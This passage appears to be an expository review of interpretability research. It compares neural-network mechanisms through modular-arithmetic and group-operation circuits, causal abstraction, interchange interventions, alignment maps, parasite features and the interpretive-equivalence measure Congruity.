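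They describe the two attention types as "nearly" the same. They compared where in the table of sums each neuron responds most strongly, using a statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions. The distance was 0.03 between the attention types, against 0.29 between two MLP designs that combine their inputs differently. The difference between the attention types was small but statistically significant. On the symmetry test from 2023, the distance between them was 0.78, though neither that test nor the other older one sorted every network correctly. A few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also carried a wave in $a+b$, which requires some of the multiplication that was supposed to distinguish a clock.

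One of the MLP designs produced a torus, the surface of a doughnut, instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count it as the same class of solution, because a disc is a flattened torus. Each time a difference between networks appeared, a coarser description covered both. The abstract algorithm still predicts how many frequencies a network will use, but not which sums will fail first if someone deletes a frequency. That depends on how strongly the scores vary with $a-b$, which differs between the clock and pizza formulas.

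### Relabelling the inputs

The same network can also appear to use a different algorithm when its inputs are labelled differently. Earlier studies had found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime use all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. Nguyen (2026) showed in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that this result came from how the inputs were labelled.

Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from $3^0$ to $3^5$ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except 0 appears once. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up $3^5$, which is 5, the same as 12 modulo 7. Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113 and reordered its inputs by exponent before looking for waves. In the usual order, none of its 512 MLP neurons had more than 85% of its activity at one frequency. In the new order, 496 did, and the embedding had just four key frequencies,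 so the network can be described as adding exponents.

Putnam's worry about permissive descriptions also applies to relabelling, but Nguyen's relabelling comes from the arithmetic of the task rather than from a fit to the weights, so there is little freedom to make one up. The mechanism appeared in only about 80% of random seeds.

### Shuffles, matrices and cosets

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is roughly a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups, with modular addition as a special case.

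The algorithm relies on a *representation*, which assigns each operation $g$ a matrix $\rho(g)$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. An irreducible representation is one that doesn't split into smaller ones. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for its inputs $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

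$$\mathrm{logit}(c) \approx \mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

The trace of the product of the matrices for $a$, $b$ and $c^{-1}$ is largest when $c$ is the correct combination, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so each frequency in Nanda and colleagues' network is one irreducible representation.

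Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found the same family of solutions throughout, though networks learned different members of it. For shuffles of five cards, they trained 50 networks that differed only in their seed. Most learned a one-dimensional representation and a particular four-dimensional one, some learned others, and the number of representations also varied. They concluded that weak universality holds here but strong universality fails, a distinction that Barez and colleagues later applied to the whole field. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) later explained why seeds matter for modular addition. During training, one frequency comes to dominate each neuron, and the initial sizes and phases of the frequencies determine which one.

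Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on shuffles with the same architecture in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the one-dimensional representation, where matrices are single numbers. In their account, most neurons detect something like whether card 1 ends up in place 5. The shuffles that put it there form a coset.

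A neuron of this kind tests whether two shuffles in a row move card 1 to place 5. They do if the place where the first shuffle puts card 1 is the same as the place whose card the second shuffle moves to place 5. In the worked example, the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the first shuffle and the same values with opposite signs for the second, so the two values add up to zero when the places match. There are 25 such questions, one for each pairing of a card with a place, and together their answers identify the combined shuffle.

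Stander and colleagues supported this account with evidence from 128 trained networks. More than 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall. Because ReLU sets negative sums to zero, a single neuron misses some mismatches. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should fix this, and when they did so, the networks' average error fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. The matrix account does not predict this improvement. They also showed that counting the cosets shared by the true answer and a candidate produces scores that correlate with the traces, so one of the main observations behind the matrix account was equally good evidence for theirs.

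Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. The matrices in these networks rearrange a small set of vectors. For shuffles of four cards, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each shuffle moves corners to corners. A neuron that tracks a corner uses entries of the representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had said. It also gives the same value for every shuffle that sends the corner to the same spot, and those shuffles form a coset, as Stander and colleagues had said. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have this structure exactly when both earlier descriptions hold for them.

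Neither description had specified how the neurons work together. To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network, ideally faster than by trying every input. They ran the programs on 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards. The program based on the coset explanation never proved a minimum above 0%. The one based on their own explanation proved at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time that checking every input took, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. Many of those networks depart from the explanation, for instance by lacking some of the neurons it requires. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the minimum the method proves may be too low.

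All 100 networks fitted both of the earlier descriptions, so at that level of detail they have one mechanism. Wu and colleagues' more detailed explanation divides them into two groups of similar size. It also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same dimension, which Chughtai and colleagues couldn't explain in 2023. Wu and colleagues calculated that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and at least 100 for the rarer one.

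Experts published incompatible accounts of the same mechanism in these networks, even though they had every weight, every input and a branch of mathematics that describes the task completely. Interventions didn't settle which account was right. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not fit the coset account, and the results still seemed to support it. More than one explanation can pass such tests, which is also a problem for causal abstraction.

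Researchers still use both cosets and irreducible representations to describe these algorithms. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets are the common structure for all groups. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses the same family of tasks through irreducible representations. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats the two formalisms as already unified by Wu and colleagues.

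### The clock in language models

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) claims that much larger networks also use the wave algorithm, which it calls the clock. It reports that language models represent numbers as points on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line and so encodes a number's size as well as its position in a cycle. In the model the paper examines most closely, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for $a+b$ from the helices for $a$ and $b$, and later layers read the answer from it. Two other models also have a helix for $a+b$, which the paper takes as compelling evidence that all three use the clock.

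Such a helix is good evidence that the models add with waves, but weaker evidence that they use the clock algorithm, because the pizza algorithm also produces the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$, multiplied by a factor that depends on $a-b$. To tell the two algorithms apart in a language model, researchers would have to check whether the helix for $a+b$ shrinks when $a$ and $b$ lie on opposite sides of a circle.

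## Causal abstraction: the same algorithm in both networks

Researchers could argue about the clock and pizza algorithms because the networks were small enough to work out an algorithm from the weights. Nobody can do that with a large language model. To compare such a model with a small network, researchers need a test that starts from a proposed algorithm and checks whether each network carries it out. The most developed such test is *causal abstraction*. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's intermediate results has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations in the network. By this criterion, two networks share a mechanism if the same algorithm is a causal abstraction of both. The criterion isn't defined in terms of heads or layers, so it can apply to networks of any size.

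### When a simple model is faithful to a detailed one

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. An algorithm is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, intermediate results and output. A neural network is also a causal model, with a variable for every activation. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant and recomputing the variables that depend on it.

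In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) worked out when a coarse causal model is faithful to a detailed one. One of their examples is a vote in which 99 people may see either, both or neither of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each person's vote. The coarse model has only the totals for three groups of 33 voters, and the winner. An *abstraction map*, $\tau$, translates each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, here by adding up the votes in each group. If the coarse model is faithful, airing an advertisement leads to the same totals whether one runs the detailed model and adds up the votes or runs the coarse model directly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, write this condition as

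$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the detailed model, $\mathcal{H}$ is the coarse one, $i$ is an intervention on $\mathcal{L}$, and $\omega(i)$ is its counterpart in $\mathcal{H}$. "Solve" gives the resulting values of all the variables. Some interventions have no counterpart in $\mathcal{H}$. For example, forcing one person to vote yes doesn't settle the total for a group.

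The equation is too weak by itself, because Beckers and Halpern showed that two unrelated models can satisfy it in both directions if the only permitted intervention is to do nothing. They therefore added two conditions. Every state of the coarse model must correspond to some state of the detailed one, and $\tau$ must determine which interventions correspond, so that nobody can pair them up to suit the result. In the strictest version, *constructive abstraction*, each coarse variable also has its own group of detailed variables, and the groups don't overlap. These separate groups matter for locating a mechanism. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not show where the detailed model represents each variable. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) was an early application of these definitions to neural networks.

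### An interchange intervention, step by step

The usual test case is a task called hierarchical equality, which asks whether two pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched:

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$$

Given a left and a right pair, the answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, $B_1$ for whether the left pair matches and $B_2$ for whether the right pair does, and then checks whether $B_1$ equals $B_2$.

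Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network with hand-picked weights that follows this algorithm. The four neurons in its first layer compute $x_1-x_2$, $x_2-x_1$, $x_3-x_4$ and $x_4-x_3$, with negative results set to zero. The first two neurons are both zero exactly when the left pair matches, so they stand for $B_1$, and the other two stand for $B_2$. Let $a$ be the sum of the first two neurons and $b$ the sum of the other two. The remaining layers compute

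$$Y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|a-b| - 0.99\,(a+b)\big)$$

and the network's answer is "true" if $Y$ is zero.

To test whether the first two neurons really play the role of $B_1$, a researcher performs an *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching with the same swap made in the algorithm:

1. Choose a base input, such as 3, 3, 1, 2. Only the left pair matches, so the answer is "false".
2. Choose a source input, such as 4, 2, 6, 6. Only the right pair matches, so the answer is again "false".
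3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give $B_1$ the value it has for the source input, which is "false". $B_2$ is also "false", so the algorithm now predicts "true".
4. Run the network on the base input, but give the first two neurons the values they have for the source input. Compare its answer with the prediction.

| Run | First-layer neurons | $Y$ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | False |
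| Source | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.02 | False |
| Base with the source's first two neurons | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | True |

The network's answer changes to "true", as the algorithm predicts. Neither input produces that answer on its own, so the swap can't have carried over the source's answer.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. A perfect score on every possible swap would mean the algorithm fits the network exactly, at least for activations that real inputs can produce. In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps and often accept a lower score. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing gives about 50%.

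The choice of algorithm determines how detailed the comparison is. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat ordinary tests of behaviour as a limiting case in which the algorithm has an input, an output and no intermediate steps. They also note that abstractions can be chained, so if an algorithm fits a network, a simplification of that algorithm fits it too. A researcher wants to know how much detail the algorithm can contain before it stops fitting one of the two networks.

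### Finding a variable in a trained network

The hand-built network uses separate neurons for each variable, but trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, earlier work on a network trained to do hierarchical equality found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. Rotating a layer's activations was enough to reveal the variables.

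Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues explain this with two neurons that store two bits in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees. When both bits are 1, the neurons' activations are about 1.28 and 0.60. When only the second bit is 1, they are about 0.34 and 0.94. Turning off the first bit changes both neurons, so neither neuron stores that bit by itself. Each coordinate holds one bit after a rotation that undoes the tilt.

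An *alignment map* generalises this idea. It is an invertible function $\phi$ that converts a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable of the algorithm. To swap the variable, a researcher applies $\phi$ to the base and source activations, exchanges the relevant coordinates, converts the result back with the inverse of $\phi$, and lets the network continue. If $\phi$ is a rotation, the new activations are

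$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the variable's subspace.

*Distributed alignment search* is a method for learning the rotation. In the summary that *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) gives, it pairs each variable of the algorithm with a $k$-dimensional subspace of a rotated layer. It works as follows:

1. The researcher proposes an algorithm, picks a layer and fixes $k$.
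2. They draw many base and source inputs, choose which variables to swap, and calculate what the algorithm would output after each swap.
3. They start with an arbitrary rotation and perform the same swaps in the network.
4. They adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the algorithm's predictions more probable as outputs of the network, whose own weights stay the same.
5. They measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs of inputs that they did not use to fit the rotation.

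To compare a small model with a large one, a researcher can search each for the same algorithm. The two rotations act on spaces of different dimensions and don't need to have anything in common, because only the algorithm links the models. The fourth step is the weak point because the search selects a map that makes the network agree with the hypothesis, so a high score may be due more to the map than to the network.

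### Many explanations for one small network

Even a perfect score only shows that an algorithm fits, and other algorithms may fit just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how often this happens in networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, trained on XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether only the first is true or only the second is, so it produces different intermediate results.

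They searched for explanations in two directions. Starting from the network, they removed neurons and connections in every combination and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Starting from algorithms, they took only two candidates and tried to match their intermediate gates to groups of neurons. Both candidates reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, and there were 159 perfect ways to place them in the network. They used no rotations, so this ambiguity doesn't depend on powerful alignment maps.

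The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings went from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements went from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, though the reduction levelled off at about four gates. Language models learn far more tasks, which might reduce the number of rival explanations, but nobody can list all the circuits in a language model to check. Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s.

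Preferring simpler explanations did not leave only one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for one network but causes trouble when comparing two. Suppose algorithms A and B both fit a small network, and only A fits a large one. A researcher who tests only A will report a shared mechanism and miss the difference between the networks. Testing the same rival algorithms on both networks would reveal the difference.

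### Any algorithm fits any network

The other main objection concerns the alignment map. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, or even a linear function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

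1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps of values that actual inputs can produce, which are the ones researchers use in practice. Under the second assumption, the activations completely identify the base and source inputs, so a sufficiently complicated map can, in effect, look up what the algorithm would output after the swap. Under the third, some setting of the activations produces that output, and the map can move the network there. The map then computes the result that the researcher credits the network with computing.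 Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are mild and show, for example, that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

In a small logic circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard, a map supplies structure that the two-step algorithm for hierarchical equality needs and the circuit seems to lack. Component $D_1$ records whether the left pair matches, but nothing uses it. Component $D_2$ computes the final answer in one step from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$. Suppose someone defines $B_1$ as $D_1$, and $B_2$ as whether $D_1$ equals $D_2$. If only the left pair matches, $D_1$ is true and $D_2$ is false, so $B_2$ is correctly false. If $B_1$ is then changed to false while $B_2$ stays false, $D_1$ must become false and $D_2$ must become true, so the output is "true", as the two-step algorithm predicts. The output changes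 only because the definition of $B_2$ forces $D_2$ to change with $B_1$ while $B_2$ is held fixed.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned. They trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality and compared rotations with non-linear maps, which were invertible neural networks. With rotations, accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer, which might suggest where the network keeps the two equalities. With the non-linear maps, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights.

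They then turned to the Pythia language models and indirect object identification, the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, making it much coarser than the circuit Wang and colleagues found. They tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with all four. The fit was near-perfect for models of every size with random weights, and lower for the two smallest models after training. These models violate the fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs in practice outside the cases the theorem covers.

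By this unrestricted criterion, a model that cannot do the task has the same mechanism as one that can, which is absurd. Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that the result is a modern version of Putnam's worry about automata. Philosophers had hoped to avoid this worry by requiring causes and effects to match, as well as sequences of states. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough without some limit on the map.

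### Restricting the map

The most common limit is to allow only linear maps, usually rotations. This relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. If this is true, a linear map can find whatever is encoded, and anything that needs a more complicated map is suspect. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding. But some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length, an encoding that rotations alone would miss.

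An alternative is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the property itself, so researchers can infer little about the network from the probe's success. They proposed remedies such as plotting accuracy against complexity or measuring how much information it takes to describe the probe but, as Sutter and colleagues note, never settled on one. Plotting accuracy against complexity for alignment maps would at least show whether a good fit needs a complex map, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

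Comparing trained networks with random ones gives some support for restricting the map to linear functions. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn indirect object identification after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had begun to learn the task. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would expect if the maps were detecting something the model had learned. But their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's, so even the linear maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

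### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also give false matches. They tested an algorithm that no competent model of English should follow, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. The algorithm would continue "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

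A model can contain one direction that separates men from women and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map can combine the two even if the model does not use gender to set the verb. For example, suppose the first number in each pair is gender, with −2 for the man and 2 for the woman, and the second controls the verb, which is singular if the number is negative and plural if it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so the man is at (−2, −1) and the woman at (2, −1). Using the formula for rotations above, we replace only the man's component along the diagonal between the two axes with the woman's. This adds 2 to both of his numbers, giving (0, 1), and the verb becomes plural. The swap therefore makes it look as if gender controls the verb, although the two are unconnected in the model.

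Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a *parasite feature*. They proved that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever the two directions exist and the inputs are far enough apart along the first. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In experiments, they used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, with an extra linear step on two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, these maps made the false rule about gender appear to have a strong causal effect. Pure rotations had some effect but did not align the two features consistently.

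Sutter, Yao and colleagues also tested a more plausible rule. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a model does this too, replacing its "carry" variable with the value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work using rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible maps found something that passed the test. However, when they deleted the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence against the match, but it isn't conclusive, because models can compensate for a deletion, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small do.

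The geometry of the match was another warning sign. For both the gender rule and the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. For real agreement between subjects and verbs ("the key is", "the keys are"), a single direction could do both. Besides reporting a match's accuracy, researchers can therefore check it by deleting the subspace and examining the subspace's geometry.

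### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to the triviality result by separating implementation from explanation. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and accept that something can count as an implementation even when every map is permitted. They accept this because the map lets a researcher control the network, since each change to the algorithm corresponds to a change in the network with the predicted effect. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation, because people usually want an explanation to predict what the system will do next as well as account for the behaviour already recorded.

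Suppose a child succeeds at hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If she is using the two-step algorithm, and can tell up from down, she should also succeed with arrows. If she fails, the algorithm describes at most what she does with shapes and faces. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that variables found in a language model with linear maps help predict whether it will answer correctly when a task is altered, for example by changing the currency in a question about whether a price lies between two amounts.

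The elaborate maps did poorly on a test of this kind. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues fitted a map for indirect object identification on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. The maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set would not have exposed the problem. The new inputs have to differ in a way that should not affect the algorithm but would lower the accuracy of a map that had memorised its training examples.

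This is the best of the replies, because it tests the claim that people want to make. It doesn't entirely replace a limit on the map, because a parasite feature could carry over to new sentences if the same two directions still separated the subjects and controlled the verb. Prediction is a better safeguard when researchers also check how the model behaves without intervention. The false rule about gender fails that check, since Pythia-1B doesn't use plural verbs after "the woman".

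### Comparing a small model with a large one

To compare models of different sizes, the researcher has to fix the class of maps in advance and use the same class for both. Suppose rotations reveal an algorithm in the small model but not in the large one. A researcher who tries more and more complex maps on the large model will eventually succeed, but an eight-layer map would also have succeeded on a large model with random weights, so the two results would not show that the models share a mechanism.

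The reverse mistake is to treat a failed search as proof that the mechanism is absent. The large model might encode the variable non-linearly, or across more dimensions than the researcher allowed. The failure shows only that the researcher did not find the algorithm in the layers tested using this class of maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect different kinds of systems to need different restrictions, and this may also be true of models of different sizes. To use a broader class for the large model, a researcher would need separate evidence for it, such as a different task on which that class recovers a known variable and rejects false ones.

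Using the same class still gives the larger model an advantage. Choosing a $k$-dimensional subspace of a layer with $d$ activations involves $k(d-k)$ free parameters. For a single direction, that is 511 in a layer of 512 activations and 4,095 in a layer of 4,096. The larger layer has more directions that might pass by chance, so the same score can be weaker evidence in the larger model. The steep growth in the counts that Méloux and colleagues reported is consistent with this, although their networks were tiny.

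Controls can correct for some of this. Running the same search on an untrained copy of each model shows how accurate the map can be without any learned mechanism. This control may miss parasite features, since they rely on directions the model learns in training, but a decoy algorithm, such as the rule about gender and verbs, can detect them. If the decoy scores as well as the real hypothesis in the large model, the score is not evidence for the real hypothesis.

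All these tests require someone to propose an algorithm first, and Méloux and colleagues point out that there is no systematic way to choose candidates. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a criterion, interpretive equivalence, that does not require a proposed algorithm.

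## Testing for a shared algorithm without naming it

Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva (2026) introduced interpretive equivalence in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* because they wanted a way to tell whether two models carry out the same algorithm without first writing that algorithm down. One use they have in mind is reducing a large model to a small one. If the two were equivalent on some task, researchers could analyze the small model and apply what they learned to the large one.

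### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva use the word *interpretation* for an algorithm, described at a fixed level of detail, that is a causal abstraction of a network's circuit and matches the circuit's output to within a chosen error. An *implementation* of an interpretation is any setting of a network's weights that the interpretation fits, using an alignment map from a class the researcher fixed in advance. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. In their conference slides, Sun and Toneva explain informally that suitable changes to one model should make it look like the other. They compare whole sets of networks because, as Méloux and colleagues showed, one circuit can fit many algorithms and one algorithm can fit many circuits.

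Two such sets will rarely be identical, so the definition needs a distance between them. The distance between two implementations is the difference between their activations over the task's inputs. Sun and Toneva extend this to sets with the *Hausdorff distance*, which is the largest distance from a member of either set to the nearest member of the other.

Suppose implementations were points on a line, with those of algorithm $A_1$ at 0, 1 and 2, and those of $A_2$ at 1, 2 and 6. The point of $A_1$ farthest from $A_2$ is 0, whose nearest point in $A_2$ is 1, a distance of 1. The point of $A_2$ farthest from $A_1$ is 6, whose nearest point in $A_1$ is 2, a distance of 4. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of these, 4. Two algorithms can therefore share most of their implementations and still be far apart, if one has an implementation unlike any of the other's.

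*Interpretive compression*, written $\kappa$, is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. On the ruler, it is 2 for $A_1$ and 5 for $A_2$. Compression measures how much detail an interpretation leaves out. If the interpretation is the complete circuit and only one alignment map is allowed, it has a single implementation and its compression is zero. If the interpretation specifies only inputs and outputs and every map is allowed, any circuit that gives the right answers implements it, and compression is as high as possible.

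The criterion has to fix the level of detail, because otherwise any two models with the same outputs would meet it. Sun and Toneva prove that such models always share at least one interpretation, the one with no intermediate steps. They also describe a network that runs two models' circuits side by side and averages their answers. Both circuits are abstractions of this network, even if they share only their outputs.

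The definition also requires both sets of implementations to use the same architecture. To compare a small model with a large one, a researcher has to choose one of the two architectures and ask how each algorithm could be implemented in it. Sun and Toneva suggest choosing the one with less compression, provided it can implement each algorithm in at least one way.

### The Congruity algorithm

Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples with a procedure called *Congruity*. They assume that altering a component outside the circuit leaves the algorithm unchanged, so each alteration produces a new implementation. For a small and a large model, the procedure is as follows:

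1. Make two variants of the small model, $S$ and $S'$, and two of the large model, $L$ and $L'$.
2. Record the activations of all four on the same inputs.
3. Add a point to the total if $S$ is at least as close to $S'$ as it is to $L$.
4. Add a point if $L$ is at least as close to $L'$ as it is to $S$.
5. Repeat these steps $n$ times and call the total number of points $s$. Congruity is $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

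If the two families of variants are indistinguishable, a variant's sibling is closer about half the time. The two comparisons in each round then yield one point on average, and Congruity is 1. If siblings are always closer, each round yields two points and Congruity is 0.

"Close" here means that a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's with little error. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the activations of two networks, with all layers joined together, the distance is

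$$d_{\text{repr}} = \max\Big(\min_{T}\|T H_1 - H_2\|,\ \min_{U}\|H_1 - U H_2\|\Big)$$

where $T$ and $U$ are linear maps that may rotate or shrink vectors but not stretch them. The formula takes the worse of the two directions, so a network that merely contains the other's information, along with a lot more, does not count as close. The ban on stretching is important because an unrestricted linear map can fit almost anything when a network has more activations than the researcher has examples.

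The final formula has a blind spot, which the last row of this table shows.

| How often $S'$ is closer to $S$ | How often $L'$ is closer to $L$ | $s/n$ | Congruity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 75% | 75% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the small model's variants are almost identical, while the large model's variants are each 10 units away from them and 14 units away from one another. A variant of the small model is then always closer to its siblings than to the other family, and a variant of the large model never is. Congruity is a perfect 1, even though the two families are easy to tell apart. Reporting the two percentages separately would reveal such cases, but Sun and Toneva report only the combined score.

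### What the bounds guarantee

Sun and Toneva prove two bounds that connect the measurable distance between activations to the distance between interpretations, $d_{\text{interp}}$, which is what researchers want to know:

$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 2\omega + d_{\text{repr}} + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$$

$$d_{\text{interp}} \ge \frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1) + 1}$$

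| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\kappa_1, \kappa_2$ | The compression of each interpretation |
| $d_{\text{repr}}$ | The measured distance between the two models' activations |
| $\delta_1, \delta_2$ | How far each model's layers are from being linear recodings of its output |
| $\Delta$ | A limit on how much the two models' outputs differ on the task |
| $\omega$ | How much of the relevant difference between circuits the activations fail to show |
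| $\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)$ | The largest factor by which a small change in the circuit can change the activations |

According to the upper bound, two models with similar activations and outputs can't have very different interpretations, as long as neither interpretation leaves out much detail. In the ruler example, the two compressions add up to 7, so the bound is at least 7 even though the true distance is 4. Similar activations therefore establish less about a coarser algorithm. The lower bound is meant to show that very different activations rule out equivalence unless the $\delta$ terms and $\Delta$ account for the difference.

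Sun and Toneva conclude that similar activations are both necessary and sufficient for equivalence, but a lemma in their appendix implies that their bounds are much weaker than this suggests. Their definition of a representation requires that one linear map can turn each layer's activations into the model's output with an error below $\delta$, and that another can turn the output back into the activations equally well. One model's activations can therefore be mapped to the other's by converting the first model's activations into its output, swapping that output for the second model's, and converting the result into the second model's activations. The errors add up to at most $\delta_1 + \Delta + \delta_2$, so $d_{\text{repr}}$ can never exceed that sum. The numerator of the lower bound is therefore never positive, so the bound never rules anything out.

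By the same argument, similar activations are only limited evidence of a shared algorithm. If the $\delta$ terms are small, two models with the same outputs must have similar activations, whatever algorithms they use. We would expect the terms to be large in early layers that have not yet computed the answer, and large terms dominate the measurement.

A third result predicts that siblings will usually be closer when two interpretations differ. The reasoning works only if the two interpretations are further apart than implementations of the same interpretation are from each other. The printed formula omits this condition, so it would guarantee that siblings are closer even when the two algorithms are identical. The case for Congruity therefore depends on how well it performs in experiments.

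### Sorting and counting

Sun and Toneva's first experiment used a task with known algorithms, which they had written themselves. Given ten numbers between 1 and 10, a network has to decide whether every number occurs exactly once. Four of their six algorithms begin by sorting the list. One of these then checks whether the gaps between neighbours are all equal, and another checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two, which they call counting-based, look for repeats, since ten numbers from 1 to 10 without a repeat must include every number in that range.

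Sorting the three numbers 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. The gaps are 1 and 1, neither of which is 0, so the answer is yes. One of the counting algorithms instead replaces each number with how many of the others are smaller, which gives 2, 0, 1. No count repeats, so the answer is also yes. For 1, 2, 2, the gaps are 1 and 0 and the counts are 0, 1, 1, so both algorithms answer no.

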